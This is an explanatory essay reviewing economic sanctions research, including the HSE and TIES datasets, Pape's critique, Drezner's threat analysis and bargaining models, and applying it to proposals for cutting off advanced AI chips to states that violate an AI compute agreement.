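# Threatened and Imposed Economic Cutoffs: What Sanctions Research Says About Withholding AI Chips

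## What is an economic cutoff, and when does it count as a success?

An economic cutoff is a restriction on trade, finance, aid or technology that one state, or a group of states, uses to change another state's behaviour. Most scholars call it an economic sanction. It can be as broad as an embargo on all commerce or as narrow as a ban on a single export. States have used cutoffs since at least 432 BC, when Athens shut the traders of Megara out of its markets. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) traces the hope that they might replace war to the aftermath of the First World War. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) counts about 600 sanction programmes in force worldwide in 2023, up from about 200 ten years earlier.

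The state that threatens or imposes the cutoff is the sender, the state whose conduct it wants to change is the target, and the change it asks for is the demand. In 1989 India partly closed its border with Nepal after Nepal bought antiaircraft guns from China. India was the sender, Nepal the target, and the demand was that Nepal stop buying Chinese weapons. Many cases begin with a threat stage, which runs from the first warning until any cutoff begins. The imposition stage lasts as long as the cutoff is in force. Some cases end at the threat stage. When Paraguay's army chief defied his dismissal in 1996 and gathered 5,000 troops at the edge of the capital, the members of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, warned that they might expel the country. The coup attempt collapsed and no sanctions followed.

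Governments also use cutoffs for denial, which means keeping the target from having the goods whatever it does. A coercive cutoff, by contrast, carries a condition and ends when the target complies. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc and so hold back Soviet power. One measure can serve both purposes. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape 1997) gives the example of the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War. The Allies intended it to weaken the German army and to make the German public force its government to surrender, but it achieved only the first aim.

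Coercion is either deterrence, which persuades a state not to start something, or compellence, which persuades it to stop or reverse something. Western governments threatened Russia with sanctions before February 2022 to deter an invasion of Ukraine, then imposed them in part to compel a withdrawal. Deterrence is much harder to study, because a state that was deterred looks the same as one that was never going to act. Hufbauer and colleagues score only changes in the target's own conduct, and they concede that some sanctions they scored as failures may have discouraged later offenders. They cite a 2007 statistical study by Petrescu, who found that sanctions on one party to a militarized conflict modestly reduced new conflicts over the next five years, both by that party and by states in a similar position.

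### The two main datasets

Until the 1980s, most research on sanctions consisted of single case studies, usually of famous failures such as the League of Nations' attempt to get Italy out of Abyssinia. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott changed that with a list of cases that scholars still call HSE, after their initials. The third edition covers 174 cases, from the 1914 blockade of Germany to threats against Ecuador in 2000. Some cases have several targets, goals or phases, so the statistics are based on 204 observations.

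The three drew their cases largely from existing histories of individual episodes. They looked for a "withdrawal, or threat of withdrawal, of customary trade or financial relations" made to pursue a foreign policy goal. They left out ordinary commercial negotiations and, with a few exceptions such as CoCom, export controls on weapons and related supplies. They acknowledge that they probably missed many disputes between smaller powers, which English-language sources cover poorly, and threats that governments made in private and never carried out. Only 11 of the 174 cases ended at the threat, so HSE mostly records imposed sanctions.

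Hufbauer and colleagues grade each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the two grades and count a product of 9 or more as a success. A case scores 9 if the sender achieved part of its goal and sanctions contributed substantially. If the sender achieved everything but sanctions contributed little, the case scores 8 and counts as a failure. The grades are judgments that rely on the conclusions of earlier historians.

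The other main dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), was created to address a weakness in this design. A target that expects costly sanctions may give in before the sender imposes them, and a list of imposed sanctions will miss that case. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) describes how the team searched news archives and newspaper indexes for words such as "embargo" and "asset freeze", wrote a summary of each candidate case, and had coders fill in the variables from the summaries. The dataset contains 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 and only threatened them in the other 567. Nearly half of all the cases, 672, are pure trade disputes.

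A TIES case opens on the day a sender threatens sanctions or, if it gives no warning, on the day it imposes them. An official's remark or a bill before a legislature counts as a threat if it raises the possibility of sanctions and identifies the offending conduct. The case closes when the target satisfies the sender, or when the sender lifts the sanctions or clearly abandons the threat. Many threats fade from the news, so the coders also close a case after a year without any mention of it. If the sender later repeats the threat, they open a new case. As a result, one long dispute can enter the data as several short cases.

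The coders treat standing laws differently. The United States, for instance, has laws that promise sanctions against countries that test nuclear devices or sponsor terrorists. Morgan and colleagues open a case only when a country is in breach of such a law. They argue that counting every law-abiding state as the target of a successful threat would vastly overstate what threats achieve. The rule is sensible, but a penalty clause in an international agreement on AI would also be a standing threat, and TIES coders would record no case for the states it deterred from violating the agreement.

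### The dispute over 34 percent

In the 1990 second edition of their book, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott listed 115 cases and credited sanctions with success in 40 of them. They put the success rate at 34 percent, well above what most earlier scholars would have guessed. The number also mattered outside universities. In December 1990, Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably drive Iraq out of Kuwait, though it might take a year or two.

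Pape re-examined the 40 successes and kept five. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the concession came after the sender had threatened or applied sanctions, and no other explanation was more credible. He excluded 18 cases under the last condition because he judged that force had decided the outcome. HSE had counted Nigeria's blockade of Biafra as a success, for example, but Biafra held out until 200,000 Nigerian troops had overrun its last strongholds. In eight more cases he found no meaningful concession. Taiwan, for instance, promised to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel but continued. He excluded six others as commercial disputes, mostly over compensation for nationalized property, and could not classify three.

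In the five that survived, the Soviet Union released six Britons accused of spying (1933), South Korea dropped plans for a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant (1975), Canada left its embassy in Tel Aviv (1979), El Salvador kept three murderers in prison (1987), and Nepal reached an agreement with India over Chinese arms. Five out of 115 is a little over 4 percent. Pape also removed wartime blockades, trade disputes, strategic embargoes and duplicates from the total, which left 85 cases and a rate of 6 percent, or 9 percent if the undecided cases are counted as successes.

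Some of his judgments are debatable. He attributes the British and French retreat from Suez in 1956 to Soviet nuclear threats, citing evidence of the British prime minister's fears, but many historians put more weight on American pressure against the pound. He also re-examined only the claimed successes, so his recoding could lower the number of successes but never raise it.

Elliott answered Pape in *International Security* in 1998, and Pape defended his position in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. In their third edition, Hufbauer and colleagues added cases from the 1990s and again found a success rate of 34 percent, with 70 successes in 204 observations. They kept the expropriation disputes because, they argued, these often concealed ideological conflicts during the Cold War. They also defended their standard for success, under which sanctions must have contributed substantially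 to the outcome but need not be its only cause. They came close to Pape in warning that presidents and publics should not count on sanctions alone to achieve their declared objectives.

Baldwin, whose work on economic statecraft Pape had also criticized, considered whether the two sides were "talking about different things". That seems right, since Pape asked whether sanctions can achieve political goals on their own, while Hufbauer's group asked whether they help. The second question is more useful to a government that would combine a cutoff with alliances, inducements and military pressure, and Pape's is more useful to one that would have only the cutoff.

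A separate criticism concerned the conditions for success. Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, reanalysed the HSE data with a different statistical method and found problems that significantly affected the book's policy recommendations. The 34 percent figure is also an average over kinds of demand with very different success rates. In the third edition, senders succeeded in 51 percent of attempts to win a modest policy change, such as the release of a prisoner, 31 percent of attempts to change a regime or impair a target's military potential, and 21 percent of attempts to disrupt a minor military adventure.

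### Success rates in the newer data

TIES coders record whether the target gave in wholly or partly, the two sides negotiated a settlement, the sender backed down, or the case reached a stalemate. They also rate how well each side did on a scale from 0 to 10, but they don't judge how much credit sanctions deserve for the outcome. Outcomes are available for 1,024 cases. The other 388 were still running or had outcomes that could not be determined. Morgan and colleagues calculate every rate twice, once counting those 388 as failures and once excluding them.

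| What counts as a success | Cases | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gave in, wholly or partly | 384 | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| The same, plus negotiated settlements | 576 | 40.8% | 56% |
| Coders rated the sender's result above the target's | 454 | 32.2% | 44% |

The same data can thus give a success rate twice as high under a generous definition of success as under a strict one. The individual ratings behind the bottom row are not very reliable, because two coders often gave the same case quite different scores, though they usually agreed on which side had done better.

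Whether settlements should count as successes depends on the demand. In a tariff dispute, the sender often wants a compromise. But if a state exceeded an agreed cap on AI development and then settled by scrapping half of the excess, that would count as a success under the looser definition, even though the other parties would in effect have accepted a higher cap. The stricter figures are the better guide for arms limits, though even they mix security disputes with disputes over market access.

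The largest collection is the Global Sanctions Data Base, which includes HSE, TIES and several smaller datasets. Its fourth release contains 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Felbermayr and colleagues break the outcomes down by the sender's stated objective. The most common objective is human rights, with 455 cases. About 40 percent of those were still in force, about 40 percent had ended in total or partial success, 5 percent in a settlement and 15 percent in failure. Roughly two in three of the human rights cases that had ended were therefore successes. Sanctions to prevent a war did better than sanctions to end one, which fits the common view that deterrence is easier than compellence.

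*Boycotts, Not Bombs* (Koeze 2022), a *New York Times* article, reported overall success rates from an earlier release of the data, which had just over 1,100 cases. Senders had at least partly achieved about half of their stated goals and fully achieved about 35 percent. These figures cover only imposed sanctions and are probably too high, because the researchers take outcomes from official statements, mostly the sender's, and a government that wants to lift an old sanction has an incentive to say it worked. Felbermayr and colleagues themselves advise caution about such declarations when they come after many years.

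### Who controls the supply of AI chips

Advanced AI chips are the processors that companies use, many thousands at a time, to train and run large AI models. The American firm Nvidia designs most of them, and AMD and Google design others. TSMC manufactures nearly all of these chips, and its most advanced factories are in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, on other tools from American and Japanese firms, and on memory chips that come mostly from South Korea. Several governments can therefore stop a sale. The United States has the broadest authority, because its Commerce Department licenses exports from American soil and also claims control over chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea also license exports, and could block a shipment or decline to join an American ban.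 China also makes its own AI chips, which Huawei designs and SMIC manufactures without ASML's most advanced machines.

Proposals to withhold chips from a state that breaks an AI agreement rely on this concentration. No such agreement is in force, but many proposed designs would cap computing power, and a state needs a steady supply of chips to have a great deal of it. A handful of governments could stop deliveries without using force, and doing so would directly penalize the activity that the agreement limits. A cutoff would combine coercion with denial, because it would give a state that exceeded the cap a reason to return to compliance and leave it less hardware with which to keep exceeding the cap. It would work as coercion only if the target believed that deliveries would resume once it complied. When the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it named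 no concession that China could make to have the restrictions lifted.

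## Do threats succeed more often than imposed sanctions?

A sender that warns a target before cutting it off gives it a chance to comply while goods still flow. If the target complies, the sender gets what it wants and its own firms lose almost nothing. Many scholars believe that threats are also more likely to work than imposed sanctions, because the targets most willing to concede do so early, and senders then impose sanctions mainly on governments that have decided to hold out. On this view, HSE's success rate of about a third understates how often economic coercion works.

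### Drezner's test

Comparing threats with imposed sanctions requires a set of disputes that includes both the threats that worked and those that did not. HSE could not provide one because only five cases in its second edition ended at the threat stage. Hufbauer and colleagues graded four of those five as complete successes.

*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) examines threats in areas where they are documented. American law sets out formal steps for threatening trade penalties in several kinds of dispute, and other researchers had already listed the cases and judged the results. Under Section 301 of its trade law, the United States threatens countries that keep out American goods. It also threatens to withdraw tariff preferences from developing countries that violate basic labour standards, and to restrict trade with countries whose environmental rules it considers too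 weak. Together the three lists cover roughly the last quarter of the twentieth century. The researchers' standard for success was fairly strict. A government that passed the law Washington wanted but did not enforce it had made only a "nominal" concession, which Drezner counts as a failure.

Of the 195 cases, 135 ended without sanctions, and targets made significant concessions in 90 of these (66.7 percent). The United States imposed sanctions in the other 60 cases and won significant concessions in 25 of them (41.7 percent). Threat-only cases had a higher success rate in all three areas, at 56 percent versus 33 percent in trade disputes, 58 percent versus zero in labour disputes, and 92 percent versus 53 percent in environmental disputes.

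The trade result is statistically the weakest, even though trade accounts for 86 of the 195 cases. Only 15 of the trade cases ended in sanctions, and a gap as large as the one Drezner found would appear by chance about one time in ten if imposing sanctions had no connection with success. The labour result is statistically significant but rests on only seven imposed cases. The environmental result and the result for all cases combined are both statistically strong. Drezner still called his findings "hardly conclusive" and asked for more research.

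### Which threats belong in the count?

The 66.7 percent figure overstates how often threats work because it leaves out threats that failed and were followed by sanctions. If the United States threatens a country, the country refuses, and the United States imposes sanctions, Drezner's tables list the case only under imposed sanctions. Threats that succeed all stay in the threat-only group, because a sender has no reason to sanction a target that has complied.

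Sorting cases this way can create a large gap in success rates however targets behave. For example, a sender might make 100 threats, of which 40 succeed. If it carries out 50 of the 60 that fail, 50 threat-only cases remain and 80 percent of them are successful. If it carries out only ten, 90 threat-only cases remain and the success rate is 44 percent. Targets respond to the threats identically in both scenarios, and only the sender's willingness to follow through differs.

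Something like this happened in Drezner's data. The procedures he chose normally begin with an official warning, so it is reasonable to assume that all 195 cases began with a threat. On that assumption, 41 environmental threats failed to win a significant concession, and the United States imposed sanctions in 38 of those cases. That left only three failures among the environmental cases that ended with a threat alone, which is why 92 percent of that group succeeded. In trade disputes, 46 threats failed, but the United States imposed sanctions in only 15 cases.

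Of all 195 threats, 90 succeeded, or 46 percent, compared with 42 percent of imposed sanctions. Counting every threat cuts their lead over imposed sanctions from 25 percentage points to less than five. In environmental disputes, imposed sanctions succeeded more often. Threats succeeded at almost the same rate in all three areas, between 45 and 47 percent, so nearly all the variation among Drezner's threat-only rates comes from how often the United States followed through.

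The recount makes a bigger difference in TIES. In *Talking to the Hand*, Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) tracked 625 threats from the dataset, which both of them helped to build. The target gave in, wholly or partly, to 134 of them. The sender carried out 285 of the 491 threats that failed, and 93 of those sanctions then succeeded. The other 206 failed threats came to nothing or ended in a negotiated settlement, which Morgan and Kobayashi don't count as a success in their main analysis. Threats therefore succeeded in 39 percent of the 340 cases where no sanctions were imposed, compared with 33 percent for imposed sanctions. However, only 21 percent of all 625 threats succeeded without sanctions being imposed.

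The last row of the table repeats the calculation for all of TIES, using the looser definition of success that includes settlements and counting cases with an unknown outcome as failures. On that definition, Morgan and colleagues found 576 successes, 262 at the threat stage and 314 after imposition. The success rate for all threats also depends on how many cases began with one. *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) reports a recorded threat in 74.6 percent of TIES cases, or about 1,053.

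| Cases | Success rate, threat-only cases | Success rate, all threats | Success rate, imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drezner: trade | 40 of 71 (56%) | 40 of 86 (47%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Drezner: labour | 15 of 26 (58%) | 15 of 33 (45%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Drezner: environment | 35 of 38 (92%) | 35 of 76 (46%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| Drezner: all three | 90 of 135 (67%) | 90 of 195 (46%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |
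| Morgan and Kobayashi | 134 of 340 (39%) | 134 of 625 (21%) | 93 of 285 (33%) |
| All of TIES, settlements included | 262 of 567 (46%) | 262 of about 1,053 (25%) | 314 of 845 (37%) |

Threat-only cases succeeded more often than imposed sanctions in every row. When all threats are counted, threats succeeded clearly less often than sanctions in both TIES rows and slightly more often in Drezner's combined data.

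### Bluffs and holdouts

A government deciding whether to threaten sanctions should care about the success rate for all threats, since it can't know in advance whether the target will resist. But that rate includes many threats the sender may never have meant, because one official's remark is enough to open a case in TIES. The parties to an AI agreement would want to know how often threats succeed when the sender is prepared to carry them out.

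We can get a rough upper limit on the success rate of serious threats by dropping the 206 threats in Morgan and Kobayashi's sample that failed without leading to sanctions. Of the remaining 419, 134 succeeded, or 32 percent, which is practically the same as the 33 percent for imposed sanctions. The true rate could be lower, because some of the 134 that worked may have been bluffs too. The same calculation for Drezner's cases gives an upper limit of 60 percent, well above the 42 percent for imposed sanctions. American threats over trade and regulation may therefore really have worked better than American sanctions, but there is no sign in TIES that this holds more widely.

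The rates also describe different groups of targets. Every target in the imposed column of Morgan and Kobayashi's sample had already refused once, so these governments were probably harder to move than average. About a third gave in anyway. Some had probably doubted that the sender would act. Elizabeth DeSombre, who compiled the environmental cases that Drezner used, found that many targets changed their behaviour within days of the first sanctions, once they realized that the United States was not bluffing. Because the targets in the imposed column had all been warned first, the success rate for imposed sanctions cannot be used to predict how a sender would do if it skipped the warning and went straight to a cutoff.

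Drezner's main claim was that earlier researchers had overlooked most successes by studying only imposed sanctions, and it does not depend on comparing these rates. In his own data, that approach would have missed 90 of 115 successes. In Morgan and Kobayashi's sample, 134 of the 227 successes, or 59 percent, came before imposition. The share falls to 45 percent for TIES as a whole, partly because TIES contains roughly 360 imposed sanctions for which the coders found no earlier threat, and these could only succeed after imposition.

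Threats seem no more likely to succeed than imposed sanctions, and in the TIES data they are less likely to. But threats still produce around half of all recorded successes, without the expense of a cutoff.

### Differences between senders and targets

Cases that end at the threat may differ in many other ways from cases that go on to sanctions. For instance, the target may be an ally or the demand may be smaller. Walentek and colleagues tried to account for this with a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They used 556 TIES cases with a public threat and controlled for, among other things, whether the dispute concerned trade or security, whether the sender was the United States, whether several states acted together, and how committed the sender had been to its earlier threats and sanctions. They compared imposed sanctions with threat-only cases,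 the comparison that favours threats, and counted settlements as successes.

Walentek and colleagues found that threats and sanctions were both more likely to work when the expected cost to the target was higher, and that this effect was about equally strong for each. At a given expected cost, they found no systematic difference between threats and sanctions. But gaps appeared for particular kinds of sender and target, so they did not find that the two are equally effective in general.

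One of these gaps concerns allies. Walentek and colleagues measured how close two states are by counting the steps between them in the network of formal alliances, so that direct allies are one step apart and states with an ally in common are two. Their estimates imply that, among direct allies, the odds of success were about half as high for an imposed sanction as for a threat alone. At two steps the odds were nearly equal, and at three steps imposed sanctions had higher odds, although few pairs in the data are that far apart. The gap closes mainly because imposed sanctions did better against distant targets, while threats did about as well against them as against allies.

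Threats also succeeded more often than imposed sanctions when the sender scored above about 6 on a 0-to-10 democracy scale, and less often when it scored below that. A common explanation is that elected leaders suffer politically at home for making empty threats. The findings on democracy and alliances lead to opposite predictions for an American threat against China, since the United States had the top democracy score in these data but is not China's ally.

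A newer dataset, EUSANCT, makes it easier to compare senders. It merges and updates TIES, HSE and a third dataset, GIGA, according to the University of Konstanz's *EUSANCT* page, and covers threats and sanctions by the European Union, the United Nations and the United States between 1989 and 2015. Weber and Schneider (2022), in *Post-Cold War sanctioning by the EU, the UN, and the US*, counted 326 cases. They found that sanctions had not become more successful over the period, and that the EU and the UN appeared to succeed more often than the United States, which used sanctions most.

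The United States has the largest economy and the most practice with sanctions, but the sanctions it imposes succeed less often than the EU's. *How Many Hands to Make Sanctions Work?* (Weber and Schneider, 2020) attributes this to differences in how credibly senders can threaten. Weber's doctoral thesis, *The Imposition and Effectiveness of Sanctions* (2019), gives a fuller account. An American president can impose sanctions by executive order, so targets tend to believe American threats, and those inclined to yield do so before sanctions are imposed. The sanctions that the United States goes on to impose therefore fall on the most stubborn targets and often fail. EU governments have to agree among themselves, and their commercial interests differ, so targets have more reason to doubt an EU threat. Some targets that would have yielded to a credible threat yield only when the sanctions arrive,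 which raises the EU's success rate for imposed sanctions.

Weber also found that the EU was less likely to impose sanctions, and imposed milder ones, when its members' economic ties with the target varied more. This supports the part of the argument about disagreement within the EU. The gap in success rates fits the argument too, but it would also appear if the EU chose easier targets or made smaller demands. If Weber is right, a high success rate for imposed sanctions can result from weak threats. The governments that control the supply of AI chips would face the same problem as the EU if they could act only jointly, because their firms would lose very different amounts of business from a cutoff.

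### What the datasets miss

Governments often have reasons to keep a threat quiet. A target may not want its own public or other states to know that it gave in. A sender may want to spare an ally embarrassment or be able to back down unnoticed. Security disputes produce the fewest public records because any documents are likely to be classified.

Threats should look less effective than they are, because a private threat that works leaves hardly any trace, while one that fails may lead to sanctions, which newspapers report. But some failed private threats are missing from the data too. Morgan and Kobayashi suspect that in most of the TIES cases without a recorded threat, the sender did make one, either behind the scenes or in a statement that the coders didn't find. If that were true of all 360 or so of these cases, the success rate for threats in TIES as a whole would fall from 25 to 19 percent.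 Counting successful private threats would raise it again by an unknown amount.

Drezner's work on Russia in the 1990s suggests how many cases a list can miss. The institute that publishes HSE recorded five cases of imposed sanctions, 40 percent of them successful. Drezner's own research on the same period found 39 Russian threats and sanctions, 59 percent of them successful. He had studied Russia's dealings with its neighbours in detail, and few other senders have been studied that closely.

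Drezner's data, like TIES, also omit violations that a state never attempts for fear of a cutoff, and deterring violations is the main purpose of a penalty clause in an arms agreement. Drezner points to a bias in the opposite direction, because a sender that expects a threat to fail may never make it. The threats that governments do make are therefore likely to be the more promising ones, and their success rate may be a poor guide to how a threat would do in a hard case.

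The coding rules of TIES also artificially lower the success rate of threats, especially for senders that often repeat them. A repeated threat can count as a new case, so a target that ignores two warnings in a single dispute may add two failed threats to the data.

### Trade disputes and security disputes

Every case in Drezner's test concerned trade, labour standards or the environment, and nearly half of TIES consists of pure trade disputes. An AI agreement would more likely involve national security. Pape thought that commercial disputes follow a different logic and removed them from his recount of HSE. Drezner answered three versions of this objection.

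Some critics say trade disputes differ from security disputes because military force is in the background only in security disputes. Drezner replied that at least six statistical studies had looked for an effect of military threats or military strength on the success of sanctions, and none had found that they helped. Critics also say the stakes in trade disputes are lower. Drezner pointed out that most demands in HSE are modest too, and that telling a state to rewrite its laws is a serious political demand. China objected to American pressure over intellectual property in much the same language of sovereignty that it used about human rights. Finally, critics say governments in a trade dispute care only about getting richer. Drezner answered that they also care about their position relative to rivals, and that the United States has used Section 301 most aggressively against its main economic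 competitors.

These replies are fair for the average security dispute in HSE, but weaker for a state that has decided to break a limit on AI development, because complying would mean giving up something it may regard as decisive for its military power. Drezner conceded that a territorial dispute matters more than a rule about fishing nets.

He also argued that the objections wouldn't matter even if they were correct. High stakes would lower the success rate of threats and sanctions alike, and most successes would still come before imposition. This assumes that high stakes affect both stages similarly, and Morgan and Kobayashi's results give some reason to doubt it. They examined disputes in which the sender wanted to prevent military action, settle a territorial conflict, or stop the target supplying weapons or materials to others. Their basic model implies that threats succeeded about 11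 percent of the time in these disputes and about 23 percent of the time in others, where the expected cost to the sender was minor. They found no significant difference of this kind for imposed sanctions.

The estimate for threats is not very firm. When Morgan and Kobayashi also modelled which disputes lead to threats, the difference was only marginally significant in one version and not significant in the other. Walentek and colleagues used a broader definition of security, which includes demands to release prisoners and attempts to destabilize a government. They also found lower odds of success for security threats, but the difference could be due to chance.

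Setting aside the trade disputes and using the rest of TIES does not solve the problem either. The remaining cases cover human rights, drug trafficking and the environment, among other issues. In 71 of the 186 non-trade cases from 2000 to 2005, the United States threatened members of the International Criminal Court, which it had not joined itself, to get them to sign treaties exempting Americans from prosecution. Those threats have little in common with a dispute over a weapons programme.

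Economic threats have sometimes worked on security issues. In 1990 the first Bush administration tied a trade agreement with the Soviet Union to Mikhail Gorbachev's promise not to use force in Lithuania. Russia used economic threats to obtain concessions from its neighbours, including the transfer of nuclear weapons. In 2001 Yugoslavia arrested Slobodan Milosevic and later handed him over to the UN war crimes tribunal after the United States threatened to withdraw aid. Drezner cites these cases as examples of what researchers should look for. They can't be used to calculate a success rate without a list of the security threats that failed.

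As in Drezner's cases, the target of a threat under an AI agreement would know exactly what the threat was and who stood behind it, because the parties would probably agree on formal steps for declaring a violation and issuing a warning. But the concession demanded looks much more like a security demand in TIES. Once a state has begun a deliberate violation, Morgan and Kobayashi's 11 percent is probably a better starting point than Drezner's 46 percent, even though the 11 percent estimate is shaky and leaves out whatever governments have achieved in private.

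## Why would a target give in to a threat rather than wait?

A government that would give in once sanctions began can save money by giving in beforehand. Most theories of sanctions start from this idea and treat a threat as a move in a bargain between two governments. Each wants to avoid the cost of a cutoff and bases its decisions on what it expects the other to do.

If both governments knew everything relevant, including how much a cutoff would hurt each of them and how much each cared about the dispute, the sender would never need to impose sanctions. If the target would rather concede than suffer the cutoff, and the sender would really impose it, the target would yield as soon as it heard the threat. If the target would rather suffer the cutoff, the sender would know that imposing it would be a waste and would make no threat. Governments often do impose sanctions, so anyone who holds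 this view has to explain why.

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off, and these also apply to sanctions. One side may not know how determined the other is, and asking doesn't help because each side has a reason to sound tougher than it is. The two sides may agree on terms but not trust each other to keep them. Or the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide, which rules out a compromise.

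Libya faced two of these obstacles after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. In 1992 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions because Libya would not hand over two suspects to Britain or the United States. *When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?* (Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz, 2005) cites research suggesting that Libyan leaders thought Washington wanted to overthrow Muammar Qaddafi and would veto the lifting of sanctions whatever they did. The demand was also hard to compromise on, because Libya could not partly hand over a suspect. The parties got round the first problem when the Security Council resolved to suspend the sanctions once Libya delivered the men. They got round the second by holding the trial in the Netherlands, in line with a Libyan proposal to use a neutral country.

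### A game with weak and tough targets

T. Clifton Morgan and A. C. Miers modeled the problem of unknown resolve as a game, which they presented at a conference in 1999 but never published. Other scholars have cited it widely, and Morgan and Kobayashi described it in full before testing it.

The game begins after the sender has made a threat. The target can yield or hold out. If it holds out, the sender can back down or impose sanctions. If the sender imposes sanctions, the target decides again whether to yield or hold out.

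| Outcome | Sender's payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Target yields to the threat | s | 0 |
| Target holds out, sender backs down | 0 | t |
| Sender imposes sanctions, target then yields | s − bC | −aD |
| Sender imposes sanctions, target stands firm | −C | t − D |

Winning the dispute is worth s to the sender and t to the target. Sanctions that stay in place cost the sender C and the target D. If the target yields after sanctions begin, the sender bears only a fraction b of its cost and the target only a fraction a of its own.

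In Morgan and Miers's model, a weak target would yield if sanctions began, while a tough target would rather bear the full sanctions than give in. The target knows which kind it is, but the sender knows only the probability p that the target is weak. Morgan and Miers also considered a target that would concede to avoid sanctions but stand firm once sanctions began. They thought such a target peculiar and left it out.

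A tough target always holds out, and the sender would back down if it knew it faced one. A weak target can therefore gain by holding out too, if the sender mistakes it for a tough one. If no weak target did this, the sender would know that any target that refused was tough and would always back down, and the weak targets would regret having yielded. If all of them did, the sender would learn nothing from a refusal and would impose sanctions whenever weak targets were common enough to make it worthwhile. Under most conditions, the only stable outcome is that some weak targets hold out and the sender imposes sanctions on some of the targets that refuse.

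In that outcome, weak targets hold out just often enough to leave the sender indifferent between imposing sanctions and backing down. Call their probability of holding out h. The chance that a target is weak and holds out is then ph, and in that case the sender gains s − bC by imposing sanctions. The chance that the target is tough is 1 − p, and then the sender loses C. Gains and losses balance when ph(s − bC) = (1 − p)C, which gives

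h = C(1 − p) / ((s − bC)p)

The sender also randomizes, imposing sanctions on a share t/(t + aD) of the targets that refuse and backing down against the rest. At that share, a weak target gains nothing on average by refusing in the hope that the sender will back down.

Suppose that 60 percent of targets are weak, a win is worth 10 to the sender, and a quick success costs the sender a quarter as much as full sanctions (p = 0.6, s = 10, b = 0.25). Suppose also that a weak target values the issue at 3 and would lose 8 from full sanctions, or 2 if it yielded once they began. The sender then imposes sanctions after 60 percent of refusals. The table compares sanctions that are low-cost for the sender with sanctions that are high-cost.

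| | Sanctions cost the sender 2 | Sanctions cost the sender 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak targets that hold out | 14% | 47% |
| Threats that succeed | 52% | 32% |
| Imposed sanctions that succeed | 17% | 41% |
| Disputes the sender wins at either stage | 57% | 49% |

A sender will impose expensive sanctions only if a refusal is fairly likely to have come from a weak target. When sanctions are expensive, more weak targets can therefore refuse before the sender starts imposing them. Threats fail more often, and the sanctions that follow succeed more often because more of the targets that refused are weak. The sender is still worse off, since it wins fewer disputes and pays more for its sanctions. Weber explains the EU's record in much the same way. If the cost rose above about 11 in this example, the sender would never impose sanctions, and no threat would work.

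The formulas for this game allow imposed sanctions to succeed more than half the time when the cost to the sender is close to or above the value of a win, which in the example means a cost above 8. Morgan and Kobayashi say that this cannot happen. At lower costs, a success rate of around 30 percent for imposed sanctions is unsurprising even if the policy of threatening them works well.

Oddly, the formula for the sender implies that a sender is less likely to impose sanctions after a refusal if they would hurt the target more. If the target would lose 16 instead of 8, the sender imposes sanctions after 43 percent of refusals instead of 60 percent. A target that refuses despite the threat of harsher sanctions is probably tough, so the sender has less reason to impose them.

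### When the target doubts the sender

In Morgan and Miers's game the target knows exactly how determined the sender is. Hovi and colleagues instead make the target the uncertain party. In their game the target decides whether to break an international norm, and the sender then does nothing, imposes lenient sanctions that the target can tolerate, or imposes harsh ones that will make it comply again. The target has only a rough idea of which kind of sender it faces.

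Suppose that a violation is worth 10 to the target, and that harsh sanctions would cost it 5 before it gave in and lost that benefit. If the sender would otherwise do nothing, the target will comply only if it puts the chance of harsh sanctions above 67 percent. If the sender would otherwise impose lenient sanctions that cost the target 4, the threshold falls to 55 percent. Lenient sanctions could never force the target to yield, but they make violating the norm less attractive.

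Hovi and colleagues assume that a target that returns to compliance keeps nothing it gained from the violation. This assumption is doubtful for an AI agreement, because a state that trained a powerful model in the meantime would still have it. If the target in the example could keep benefits worth 4, and the sender would either impose harsh sanctions or do nothing, the target would comply only if it thought harsh sanctions were more than 91 percent likely.

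In the game, a target that refuses a threat and then gives in to the sanctions must have underestimated the sender's determination or the harm the sanctions would do, and then learned better. Outside the formal game, Hovi and colleagues add a third mistake, which is to believe, as Libya apparently did, that the sender would keep the sanctions in place whatever the target did. A target that made none of these mistakes would either yield to the threat or never yield.

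Hovi and colleagues illustrate how a target can misjudge a sender's determination with the 1933 dispute between Britain and the Soviet Union, one of the five successes that survived Pape's recount. Britain threatened to act against Soviet imports unless Moscow dropped the trial of six British citizens. A Soviet court convicted five of them in April and imprisoned two. Britain imposed a far-reaching embargo a week later, the two governments were talking by June, and the Soviets released the prisoners shortly afterwards. The quick reversal suggests that Moscow had thought the threat was empty, although Hovi and colleagues concede that this is hard to prove.

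Rhodesia is their example of a target misjudging costs. Ian Smith's white minority government expected the sanctions that followed its declaration of independence in 1965 to fade. The sanctions lasted until the government agreed to give up minority rule in 1979. But by then Rhodesia was also losing a guerrilla war and South Africa's support, and historians disagree about how much the sanctions mattered.

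Hovi and colleagues therefore advise a sender that means to impose harsh sanctions to say so from the outset. If it hides its determination and then surprises the target, its sanctions will succeed more often, but it will also face more violations, and both sides will suffer from sanctions that a clear warning could have prevented.

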